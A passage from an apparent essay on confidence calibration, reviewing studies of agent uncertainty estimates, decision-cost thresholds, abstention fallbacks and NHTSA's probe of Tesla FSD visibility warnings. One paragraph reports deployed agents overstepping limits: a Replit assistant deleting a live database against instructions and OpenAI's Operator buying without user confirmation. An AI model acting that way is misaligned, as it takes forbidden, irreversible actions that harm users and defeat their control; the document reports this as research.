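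Uncertainty can also fall during a run, because an agent can ask for missing information. Suppose a booking agent doesn't know the travel date. Its confidence is 0.50 on the turn where it asks the customer and 0.95 on the next two, for an average of 0.80. A second agent guesses the date and has a confidence of 0.85 on all three turns. The guesser has the higher average, although only the first agent found out the date. An action may also have a low probability just because several others would be equally good.

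Oh and colleagues averaged confidence over turns on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, but the averages were poor predictors of success. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks, AUROCs for separating successes from failures ranged from 0.47 to 0.69 for both token probabilities and the confidence the model stated in words. On the telecom tasks, uncertainty late in the run fell more steeply in failed runs than in successful ones.

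### Calibrated steps, uncalibrated runs

An agent's confidence can refer to its current step or to the whole task, and Lin and colleagues define calibration separately for each. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if step $t$ succeeds, and let $c_t$ be the confidence in that step. Step-level calibration means that

$$P(Y_t = 1 \mid c_t = p) = p.$$

Let $Y$ be 1 if the whole task succeeds, and let $\hat{R}_t$ be the estimate, made after step $t$, of the probability that it will. Trajectory-level calibration means that

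$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}_t = r) = r \quad \text{for each } t \text{ separately},$$

counting only the runs that last at least $t$ steps.

Their first proposition is that multiplying the step confidences can give a confidence for the whole run that is too high or too low, even when every step is perfectly calibrated. The same was true of the car's detector and forecaster. The proof uses two steps whose success depends on one toss of a fair coin. Each has a confidence of 0.5, so the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds half the time and the product is too low. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the run never succeeds and the product is too high.

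For a less extreme example, suppose an agent must find a customer's booking and then work out the refund. It finds the right booking 80% of the time, with confidence 0.80, and gets the refund right 70% of the time, with confidence 0.70. Both steps are calibrated, and the product of their confidences is 0.56. But a wrong booking usually leads to a wrong refund. Suppose the refund is right 85% of the time after a right booking and 10% of the time after a wrong one. It is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10), but both steps succeed in 68% of runs (0.8 × 0.85), which is 12 points higher than the product.

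The second proposition gives the size of the error for any number of steps. Let $R$ be the probability that all $T$ steps succeed, $p_t$ the overall success rate of step $t$, and $q_t$ its success rate among runs with no earlier failure. Then

$$R - \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_{k=2}^{T} \Big(\prod_{t<k} q_t\Big)(q_k - p_k)\Big(\prod_{t>k} p_t\Big).$$

With two steps only one term remains, which in the refund example is 0.80 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.12. The gap at each step depends on $\rho_k$, the correlation between success at step $k$ and having made no earlier mistake, and on $R_{k-1}$, the share of runs with no mistake before step $k$:

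$$q_k - p_k = \rho_k\, m_k \sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}, \qquad \text{where } m_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{R_{k-1}} - 1}.$$

The factor $m_k$ rises from 0.5 when 80% of runs are still free of mistakes to 2 when only 20% are. The same correlation therefore produces a gap four times as large late in a long run.

Both propositions assume that no failed step can be repaired, so they do not cover an agent that retries a failed search. They also depend on how the evaluator labels steps. If a step counted as successful only when the task could still be completed afterwards, the coin example would no longer work, but nobody can observe that label while the agent is running. Lin and colleagues acknowledge both points. Trajectory-level calibration can be defined without either assumption, because it compares a forecast directly with the outcome.

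They measured the dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where a planner can compute how far the agent is from its goal. A step counted as right if it didn't increase that distance. With the model Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the success rates implied that 49% of runs would get through 20 steps without a mistake, but 62% did. After the first mistake, the agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal in 60% of runs but completed the task in only 10%. Its average stated confidence in that first wrong action was 0.86.

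Positive dependence between errors makes the product of the step confidences too low, so it can't explain why an agent is too confident about the whole task. A separate experiment on chains of four questions suggests a simpler cause, which is that the agent is overconfident in its individual answers and multiplication compounds the error. In the one setting where errors were measurably correlated, this overconfidence shifted the product by 0.47, while dependence shifted it by 0.05.

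### Forecasts that stay high as runs go wrong

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step for the probability that the final result would be right. The agents worked on ALFWorld tasks, with a limit of 50 steps, and on 300 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several articles, with a limit of six steps. In the table, the pooled error is the ECE over all these forecasts together. Each gap is the average forecast minus the success rate, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

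| Model and task | Tasks completed | Pooled error | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 66% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 72% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 32% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Every model was more overconfident late in its runs, though the late figure for Gemini rests on only 13 forecasts. Overconfidence must rise largely because easy tasks end early. With Qwen2.5-32B, 77% of the HotpotQA runs that finished in three steps succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the step limit. The runs still going at a late step are mostly the ones going badly, and the models don't lower their forecasts enough to match.

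Correcting all the forecasts with one curve does not help much, for the same reason that one temperature could not correct the confidence on both the day and night images. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, the single curve cut the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the overconfidence in late forecasts almost unchanged.

The forecasts were also compared with a predictor that used only the step number. In ALFWorld, that predictor ranked runs much better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen's forecasts, and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama's. Llama's forecasts thus tended to be higher in runs that failed. Recalibration reduced the pooled error of Llama's forecasts to less than 0.001, but only by making them nearly identical, as in the example of the 200 images that all received a confidence of 0.80. On HotpotQA, Gemini's forecasts ranked runs better than the step number did, but the step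 number was useless there because nearly all runs were short.

### Five models, four sets of tasks

*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) is the fullest test of older confidence scores on agents. It used five models: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. The tasks were 200 multi-turn exercises in calling software functions from BFCL-v4, and 50 airline, 114 telecom and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench. Each agent attempted each task once, with randomness set to a minimum, and the paper tested how well scores from three families predicted whether that attempt succeeded.

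- **Token probabilities.** These scores summarise the probabilities of the tokens in each action, for example by multiplying them, then combine the turns by taking the average, the lowest, the first or the last.
- **Agreement.** The agent attempts the task three more times with some randomness, and the score measures how closely these runs match the original. They might use the same set of tools, end with compatible messages or, in the judgement of another language model, reach the same outcome.
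- **Self-assessment.** The agent's own model reads the transcript and judges whether the run succeeded. The score is either the probability it gives to the word "True" or a number it states.

The table takes one score from each family and gives its lowest and highest AUROC among the five models.

| Tasks | Token probabilities multiplied, then averaged over turns | Same set of tools in repeated runs | Probability of "True" |
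|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 | 0.52–0.66 | 0.68–0.77 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Airline | 0.30–0.52 | 0.22–0.82 | 0.23–0.66 |
| Telecom | 0.36–0.73 | 0.38–0.85 | 0.61–0.85 |
| Retail | 0.32–0.64 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.59–0.71 |

Self-assessment was useful for all five models on three of the four sets of tasks. On the fourth, the airline tasks, it was worse than guessing for three of the models. Its calibration also varied widely, with an expected calibration error between 0.05 and 0.56 across the τ²-bench tasks.

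Token probabilities were the least dependable family, mainly because their results depended heavily on how the turns were combined. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks, the same score had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn. Of the 240 AUROCs in this family, 91 were below 0.5. Chance could account for many of those, but for 21 of them the whole 95% interval was below 0.5.

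These scores tend to rank failed runs above successful ones on some kinds of tasks but not others, so an engineer could not fix them by reversing them everywhere. With gpt-4o-mini, the per-token probability of the least certain turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecom tasks, where 0.5 is chance. If a company tested this score on retail tasks and then used it to decide which telecom runs to withhold, the remaining runs would have a lower success rate than if it had withheld runs at random.

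Agreement has a different weakness, which is that an agent can fail the same way every time. Qwen2.5-7B failed 31 of the 50 airline tasks in all four attempts, often repeating similar actions. The tool-agreement score had its lowest AUROC, 0.22, for this model on the airline tasks.

Repeated runs also require an environment that can be reset. An airline can't repeat a real customer's refund three times to check whether its agent would make the same decision. Bouchard and Chauhan tested an alternative with gpt-4o-mini on the airline tasks, keeping the transcript fixed and resampling only the agent's next action. This method reached an AUROC of at most 0.59. Repeating whole runs with the same model and tasks reached 0.65, but the 95% interval is wide (0.46 to 0.81) because the agent succeeded on only 12 tasks.

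Most comparisons in the study have this problem. The typical margin of error was about ±0.10, and ±0.17 where there were fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures. On airline tasks, the best agreement score beat the best self-assessment for all five models, but the difference was clear for only one. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and tasks, the best score was clearly better than chance. That figure overstates how well the scores perform, because the best one was picked from more than 20 after the results were known.

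Bouchard and Chauhan conclude that transfer is often useful but uneven, and that every score needs a new test on whole trajectories. I agree, but I would emphasize the unevenness more for anyone choosing a score in advance, because no single score worked for every model on every set of tasks.

### Learning from the shape of a run

Instead of choosing by hand how to combine the turns, an engineer can learn the combination from completed runs. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, summarise each run's token probabilities in 48 numbers of four kinds:

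- how confidence changes from one step to the next;
- how steady it is within a step;
- its level at the first and last steps;
- the size of the run, such as its number of steps and tokens.

A logistic regression $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{x} + b)$ turns the 48 numbers $\mathbf{x}$ into a probability of success, where $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. One version drops the features that contribute little. It needs only a few hundred labelled runs, and with 100 to 400 runs it had lower and steadier errors than neural networks.

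The results below are for agents answering short factual questions (SimpleQA), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and the very hard questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The middle column shows the results of applying temperature scaling to the token probabilities of the last step.

| Questions | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, trained on runs | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, trained on runs |
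|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.655 | 0.752 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.139 | 0.102 | 0.593 | 0.706 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.436 | 0.031 | 0.614 | 0.644 |

The AUROC gains of about 0.10 on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence that the shape of a run contains information about its outcome than the fall in ECE on HLE, although that fall looks like the greatest success. A constant confidence equal to the success rate would have lowered ECE on HLE just as much, and AUROC there hardly rose.

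Zhang and colleagues also trained the regression on one set of questions and applied it unchanged to others. The regression trained on SimpleQA worked slightly better on HotpotQA than one trained on HotpotQA itself (an ECE of 0.070 against 0.082). It worked much worse on GPQA than one trained on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.304 instead of 0.102 and an AUROC of 0.629 instead of 0.706.

When trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and tested on HLE, the regression ranked runs as well as it did when trained on HLE (AUROC 0.645 in both cases), but its probabilities were too inaccurate to be useful (ECE 0.504 instead of 0.031). Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the different style of reasoning that multiple-choice questions require, though a much lower success rate on HLE might explain most of it.

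Finally, they trained on all seven of their question sets and tested on GAIA, which asks agents to browse the web and handle files. This gave a better ECE than training on GAIA itself (0.118 against 0.142) but a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

### Newer models and deployed agents

Many of these results come from models much weaker than the best agents now on sale. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, completed between 11% and 26% of the tasks in each of Bouchard and Chauhan's sets. Testing the scores on leading models is difficult partly because, as Oh and colleagues note, most of these models do not consistently provide token probabilities. Outsiders therefore can't compute the token-based scores or the 48 features for them, and stated confidence is the easiest score to test.

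Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested confidence estimates from three strong coding models on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks, which require changes to several files of real software. A second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after reading the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC when told to look for bugs |
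|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The agents were clearly overconfident. Reading the finished code brought no visible gain over reading the task description, though the differences between the AUROCs are not statistically significant. Estimates made during the work were no better. Claude's fell by an average of 0.46 in runs that succeeded and 0.38 in runs that failed.

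Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's final estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, but the estimates were still barely better than guessing at identifying failures.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that mid-run confidence predicts outcomes poorly on long research tasks and better on coding tasks. It attributes the difference to coding agents changing files, which commits them to a direction, whereas a research agent can drop one line of search and start another. The agents did switch approach less often in coding tasks. Even on coding tasks, though, Kaddour and colleagues found mid-run AUROCs of only 0.49 to 0.64.

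*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on GAIA and on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, the most recent models in this group of studies. The agents rated their own confidence after each task. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. The ability to tell successes from failures had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, and these trends may not hold for them.

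Some of the measured overconfidence in such tests comes from errors in the answer keys. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors, so an agent could be confident and correct but still be marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, calibration improved for most agents, but the remaining 26 tasks are a small sample for comparing models.

None of these studies measured confidence in agents working for real customers. The users in τ-bench and τ²-bench are language models, and the confidence measures only have to predict whether the agent passes or fails a task. Rabanser and colleagues describe failures in deployment that a pass-or-fail result might not capture. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent can break such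 rules and still complete its task, so a confidence score that perfectly predicted task success could fail to flag the violation.

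## Whether the score improves decisions

A confidence score improves outcomes only if it leads a system or a person to make better decisions. A tiny error in the score can cause the wrong action, while a much larger one may have no effect.

### The threshold for braking

Suppose that a needless stop costs 1, in whatever unit we like, and that hitting an obstacle costs 99. If the probability of an obstacle ahead is $p$, driving on has an expected cost of $99p$. Braking costs 1 if the road turns out to be empty, so its expected cost is $1-p$. Braking is cheaper when $99p > 1-p$, which means when $p$ is above 1%. In general, the threshold is

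$$p^* = \frac{\text{cost of a needless stop}}{\text{cost of a needless stop} + \text{cost of a missed obstacle}}.$$

Suppose a detector correctly gives an obstacle probability of 0.1% on nine tenths of its inputs. On the other tenth it gives 0.5%, but the true probability is 2%. Its calibration error is 0.1 × 0.015 = 0.0015, which would be an excellent result on any benchmark. But 0.5% is below the threshold and 2% is above it, so the car takes the wrong action on all of the misjudged inputs, and its expected loss on each is 1.98 instead of 0.98.

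Averaged over all inputs, the expected cost rises 53%, from 0.187 to 0.287. The proper scoring rules change much less, with log loss getting about 8% worse and the Brier score less than 1% worse.

A large error can be harmless for the same reason. If the detector reports 60% on a tenth of its inputs and the true rate is 90%, that adds 0.03 to the calibration error, 20 times as much as in the previous example, but the car brakes either way.

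Calibration makes it easier to adjust the threshold when the losses change. If a truck is close behind, the loss from a needless stop might be 5 instead of 1, which raises the threshold to 5/104, or 4.8%. With calibrated probabilities, the engineer only has to change one number. With a score that ranks inputs well but isn't calibrated, the engineer needs labelled examples to find the new threshold. A good ranking is enough if the losses never change and there are plenty of labelled examples.

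Checking a score near such a low threshold takes a lot of data. If the score gives each of 100 inputs a 0.5% probability of containing an obstacle, we would expect an average of 0.5 obstacles if the score is right and 2 if the true probability is 2%. That difference is too small to detect reliably. With 1,000 inputs, we would expect 5 and 20, which are much easier to distinguish.

### Calibration for a particular use

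In *What Is Your Metric Telling You?*, Kirchenbauer, Oaks and Heim (2022) argue that the usual ECE assumes a classifier will be used in a way where only the top class matters. They break ECE into parts that an engineer can replace to suit the application.

Which probabilities an evaluator should check depends on the decision the system makes. Suppose a car brakes for pedestrians and cyclists alike, and its network gives 0.50 to pedestrian, 0.45 to cyclist and 0.05 to empty road. The usual ECE measures whether "pedestrian" is right half the time in such cases. But the car brakes for either one, so the evaluator should add the two probabilities and check whether someone is on the road 95% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest checking the top five probabilities instead of one when a doctor considers several possible diagnoses.

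Another part determines which gaps count. If the user only distinguishes ranges of confidence, such as "very low" for 0 to 0.2, a gap inside the range does no harm. For a range from $l$ to $h$ and an observed frequency $\bar{y}$, they define the error as

$$d = \max(0,\; l - \bar{y},\; \bar{y} - h).$$

With the ranges 0 to 1% and 1% to 100%, this measure counts only the errors that matter for braking. Inputs given 0.5% have a true frequency of 2%, which is one percentage point outside their range. Inputs given 60% have a true frequency of 90%, which is inside their range, so their error is zero.

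As with the usual ECE, a wide bin can hide the error. Together, the inputs given probabilities of 0.5% and 0.1% contain obstacles only 0.29% of the time. Even with narrow bins, the total is only 0.001, so someone still has to multiply the error by the costs to see that it is serious.

The evaluator can also restrict the test to certain cases, such as outputs above 0.95 that would alert a physician, or images labelled "pedestrian". But a test on images selected by label measures how well the network separates pedestrians from everything else, and not really its calibration. If a network gives 10,000 similar images a pedestrian probability of 0.01 and 100 of them show a pedestrian, it is perfectly calibrated on the full set. Among those 100 images alone, the predicted probability is still 0.01, but the frequency of pedestrians is 100%.

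Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared common correction methods on image classifiers. Many methods that lowered the usual expected calibration error (ECE) did not consistently lower other versions of ECE, and the methods' ranking on the usual ECE poorly predicted their ranking on the other versions. The comparison included no shifted data, so this disagreement arises even under benchmark conditions.

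### What a referral costs

A measure can also directly include the penalties for wrong and withheld answers. *ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) starts from a rule that goes back to a 1957 paper on character recognition. The penalty is 1 for accepting a wrong answer and $\gamma$ for withholding any answer, right or wrong. The best policy is to accept an answer if its probability of being wrong is at most $\gamma$.

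Of the 200 images, the classifier gave 100 a confidence of 0.95 and got 90 right. It gave the other 100 a confidence of 0.65 and got 70 right. The table gives the average cost per image if a hospital applies the rule to these images and treats each score as the probability that the classifier is right.

| Scores | Referral costs 0.07 | Referral costs 0.15 | Referral costs 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
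| Original, 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.215 |
| All 0.80 | 0.070 | 0.150 | 0.200 |
| Corrected, 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.070 | 0.125 | 0.200 |

The flattened score does better than the original at two of the three referral penalties. When the penalty is 0.07, the hospital accepts the first 100 answers because their scores put the chance of error at 5%, but the true chance is 10%, so it should have referred them. The corrected scores do at least as well as the other two at every penalty, yet they would have the same AUROC as the original scores.

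A developer often doesn't know the cost of a referral, $\gamma$. Estienne and colleagues therefore average the cost of the system's decisions over all values of $\gamma$, with weights proportional to $\gamma^{n-1}$. At $n = 1$, all values count equally. At $n = 0$, low values count for more, which suits applications where accepting a wrong answer is much worse than asking someone. At very large $n$, the measure is close to the error rate.

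The formulas simplify when there are very many possible answers, as with a language model. At $n = 1$, a right answer with confidence $c$ adds $(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one adds $1 + c^2$, so the average is the Brier score of the confidence plus the error rate. At $n = 0$, a right answer adds $1-c$ and a wrong one adds $1 - c - \ln(1-c)$. A wrong answer given with confidence 0.99 therefore adds 4.6 at $n = 0$ and 1.98 at $n = 1$.

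Estienne and colleagues tested three ways to get a confidence score from a language model, using 455 trivia questions. They marked the answers by hand, because automatic marking was often wrong. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower is better for every measure except AUROC.

| Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | ECUAS, $n = 0$ | ECUAS, $n = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
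| Token probabilities | 0.066 | 0.855 | 0.057 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| Probability of "True" | 0.053 | 0.813 | 0.053 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| Stated confidence | 0.049 | 0.743 | 0.054 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

Of the three methods, stated confidence has the best ECE but the worst AUROC. Its cost is the lowest at $n = 1$ but the highest at $n = 0$, where it is more than double that of the token probabilities. Someone who used ECE to choose a method for a high-stakes application would pick the wrong one.

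I would not read much into the column for $n = 1$. Asking the model to state its confidence slightly changed its answers, and it made about 27 errors instead of 29. That difference accounts for more than half of the gap between 0.113 and 0.121.

The same reversal occurs with images. On CIFAR-10, a large network called VGG19 was more accurate than a small ResNet but much more overconfident. With losses scaled so that always predicting the class frequencies gives a loss of 1, VGG19 had a lower loss than the ResNet at $n = 1$ (0.127 against 0.141) but a higher loss at $n = 0$ (0.312 against 0.237). Calibrating VGG19 reduced its loss at $n = 0$ to 0.180.

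These measures assume that the user treats the score as a probability and acts on it rationally. Estienne and colleagues say the measures may not suit a user who sets the threshold by trial and error. The measures also assign the same penalty to every withheld answer within one application, which is reasonable for scans in a queue but not for a car, because stopping can be safe on one street and deadly on another.

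### Errors that change the plan

How much a perception error matters in a self-driving car depends on how it affects the planner's choice of action. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023), a paper from the self-driving company QCraft, proposes a way to calculate this for planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility.

In one example, a car 2 metres wide is in the middle of a road 6 metres wide, with a traffic cone somewhere on a line across the road. The car can drive on, which has a utility of −10 if it hits the cone and 0 otherwise, or brake hard, which always has a utility of −5. In reality the cone is between 2 and 3 metres to the left of the centre, so the car should drive on. The perception software places it between 0 and 1 metre to the left, so the car brakes unnecessarily.

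Let $p(x)$ be the true distribution of the cone's position and $q(x)$ the perceived one. The error changes the planner's preference for driving on by

$$\int \big(q(x) - p(x)\big)\,\big(U_{\text{drive}}(x) - U_{\text{brake}}(x)\big)\,dx.$$

Here the preference falls by 10, from +5 to −5. If the software had instead put the cone between 2 and 3 metres to the right, the position error would be 5 metres instead of 2, but the integral would be zero, because the car misses the cone on either side. This harmless mistake would score more than twice as bad on a measure of position error.

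The same calculation works for uncertainty. Suppose the software reports that the cone could be anywhere on the line. The chance of hitting it is then one third, and driving on has an expected utility of −3.3. This is better than the −5 for braking, so the car correctly drives on. If braking had a utility of −3, the car would stop given the same uncertainty.

Li and Yang split every perception error into a part that changes the comparison between actions and a part that doesn't. In the cone example, the first part accounts for a third of the error's squared size. ECE doesn't separate the two, which may be one reason it was such a poor predictor of driving in the nuPlan tests.

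They also argue against the simpler approach of measuring how much an error changes the car's path. That measure would treat a wide detour around a cone that isn't there, which loses a little time, as a worse error than a slight move to one side that hits a real cone.

The method requires a planner with explicit utilities. A network that turns camera images directly into steering commands has none to use in the integral. If the utilities are wrong, for instance because someone set the penalty for hard braking too low, the measure will be wrong too.

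### When a second look is worth having

The same reasoning can determine when a car should get more information. Suppose, in the braking example, that a second look would show in time whether there is an obstacle. The car would then always choose correctly and incur no loss, so the second look is worth the expected loss of the best action without it, which is the smaller of $99p$ and $1-p$.

| Probability of an obstacle | Best action without a second look | Value of the second look |
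|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Drive on | 0.10 |
| 1% | Either | 0.99 |
| 50% | Brake | 0.50 |

A second look is worth almost twice as much when the detector assigns a 1% probability to something being in the road as when it assigns 50%, because at 1% the possible decisions are about equally good. The usual measures put uncertainty highest at 50% and low at 1%, so a system that requests help whenever its confidence is low would not request it at 1%.

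In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a driving system on this idea. A fast program in the car does the driving, and a large vision-language model in a data centre can identify unusual objects and suggest a manoeuvre. To decide whether to consult the large model, the system generates several versions of the scene that are consistent with what the car has detected. It runs the planner on each version and estimates how much resolving the uncertainty would improve the plan. It sends a query only if the improvement would justify it and the reply is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle. If the reply is late or unusable, the car keeps its own plan.

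The system was tested in the CARLA simulator against a car that never asks for help and one that asks at fixed intervals. On a 110-metre route with four unfamiliar objects, the new system asked twice and finished in 22.4 seconds on average. The car that asked every 5 seconds made four queries and took 24.1 seconds, and the car that never asked took 25.9 seconds. At a crossroads with a slow vehicle ahead, the new system finished in 17.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 for the fixed-interval car, because it asked for help while following the vehicle and then overtook it.

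In slower tests with at most one unfamiliar object, however, fixed intervals were slightly faster than the new system. With two unfamiliar objects, the new system was faster and succeeded over 6% more often, but with 30 runs per setting, that is a difference of about two runs.

A bigger gap in the comparison is that Chen and colleagues did not test the approach they criticise, a car that asks for help whenever its perception confidence is low. Their results show that well-timed queries work better than queries on a fixed schedule, but not how much of the gain comes from consulting the planner rather than from asking when something looks unclear.

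The system also still depends on an ordinary confidence score to spot unfamiliar objects. The detector in the car caught 61% of objects of kinds not used to set the threshold. If the detector misses an object, or confidently mistakes it for something harmless, the planner receives no signal of uncertainty about it.

### What a running system does when it abstains

A deployed system, such as the delivery drone, still has to do something when it withholds a low-confidence answer, and that fallback can be worse than acting on the answer.

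*Confidence-Gated Vision-Only Heading Alignment for UAV–UGV Cooperative Systems* (Ahmari, Hemmati and colleagues, 2026) measured whether confidence checks improve the decisions of a drone that has to align itself with a ground robot. A fixed program predicts the correct heading from the box around the robot in the camera image. A gate passes the prediction on as a command only if the box is large enough and the last few predictions agree. These two checks are simple substitutes for a confidence score.

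When the gate is closed, the system can fall back on repeating the last command or moving part of the way from it towards the new prediction. Ahmari and colleagues tried both on recorded data, with and without added noise. The table gives the average error in degrees.

| Condition | Predictions accepted | Error if every prediction is used | Error of accepted predictions | Error of all commands, repeating the last | Error of all commands, moving part of the way |
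|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 96% | 0.094 | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Noise in box size | 54% | 0.228 | 0.166 | 0.350 | 0.248 |
| Noise in box position | 1.6% | 0.748 | 0.440 | 3.215 | 0.496 |

Selective risk counts only the accepted predictions, and by that measure the gate succeeded in every row. But when the fallback was to repeat the last command, the gate made the commands the drone would receive less accurate in every row. With noise in the box position, the error in those commands more than quadrupled, because the gate rejected predictions for so long that the last command was badly out of date.

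The better fallback removed most of this damage, but in two of the three rows the drone would still have been more accurate without the gate. The gate did make the commands much smoother when there was noise, which has some value for a drone.

The gate may have contributed little even to the improvement in the last row. With 98% of predictions rejected, moving part of the way each time amounts to averaging the recent predictions, which reduces noise on its own. Ahmari and colleagues did not test averaging without a gate. They also used recorded data, so the commands could not affect later camera images.

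Stopping isn't always a safe fallback for a car. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so outsiders can't tell whether low confidence played a part. Even so, the crashes are a reminder that a needless stop, which carried a penalty of 1 in the braking example, can be fatal.

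### Handing the decision to a person

The other common fallback is to hand the case to a person. Suppose a diagnostic program is perfectly calibrated, with a confidence of 0.95 on the easy half of the scans and 0.70 on the hard half. A doctor working alone is right on 85% of the easy scans and 80% of the hard ones. The program and the doctor are each right 82.5% of the time overall.

A doctor who follows the program when its confidence is 0.95 and relies on her own judgement when it is 0.70 will be right 87.5% of the time. If she always follows the program, or always ignores it, she will be right 82.5% of the time, and seeing the score doesn't help her. The score is equally well calibrated in all three cases. To benefit from it, she also needs to know that she is better than the program on hard scans, and it's possible that nobody has measured this.

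People may also find the number hard to use. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite earlier research finding that people reason poorly about continuous quantities such as probabilities, especially very small ones. In the braking example, the decision depended on the difference between 0.5% and 2%. The researchers propose showing ranges such as "very low" instead of exact values, and checking calibration against those ranges. They tested classifiers, not people, so their results don't show whether people make better decisions with such a display.

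A driver also has little time to respond to a warning. At 65 mph, a car covers 29 metres every second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 104 metres to stop. The driver therefore needs a warning at least 3.6 seconds before the collision to avoid a stationary vehicle by braking. A driver who has been looking at a phone will need longer.

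The usual measures of failure detection don't reflect whether a warning comes early enough to act on. An evaluator who labels whole drives as "fog" or "no fog" will count the monitor as correct even if it detects the fog only half a second before a crash.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

The best-documented case of a warning that came too late, or not at all, comes from an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. FSD steers and brakes while the driver is supposed to supervise, and it relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view is impaired.

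NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes in poor visibility. The agency closed that phase on 18 March 2026 with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

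On the same day, NHTSA opened the next phase, an engineering analysis that covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, and added six recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one, and in March it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

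The case is evidence that a monitor can fail by not warning the driver in time. Tesla has not published the detector's design or test results, so we cannot tell whether ECE, AUROC or any other benchmark measure gave a misleading result. We also cannot work out from the nine crashes how often the detector fails, because a warning that prevents a crash leaves no crash report. There may have been more than nine, since Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly.

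In a letter of 2 July 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA demanded, among other data, the numbers that would settle whether the score improves decisions. It asked for the confidence value at which the system alerts the driver, and for counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages.

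Much of the letter is about the driver. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system had failed in the conditions, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and the agency wants to know why. It also asks what Tesla did to reduce false alarms and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether this caused more missed detections. As in the braking example, this tradeoff depends on where the threshold is set, and Tesla's choice applies to millions of cars.

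A driver also needs a reason to take an alert seriously. The letter asks Tesla whether each of 15 public statements about FSD is accurate. One is a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to someone who had said it struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

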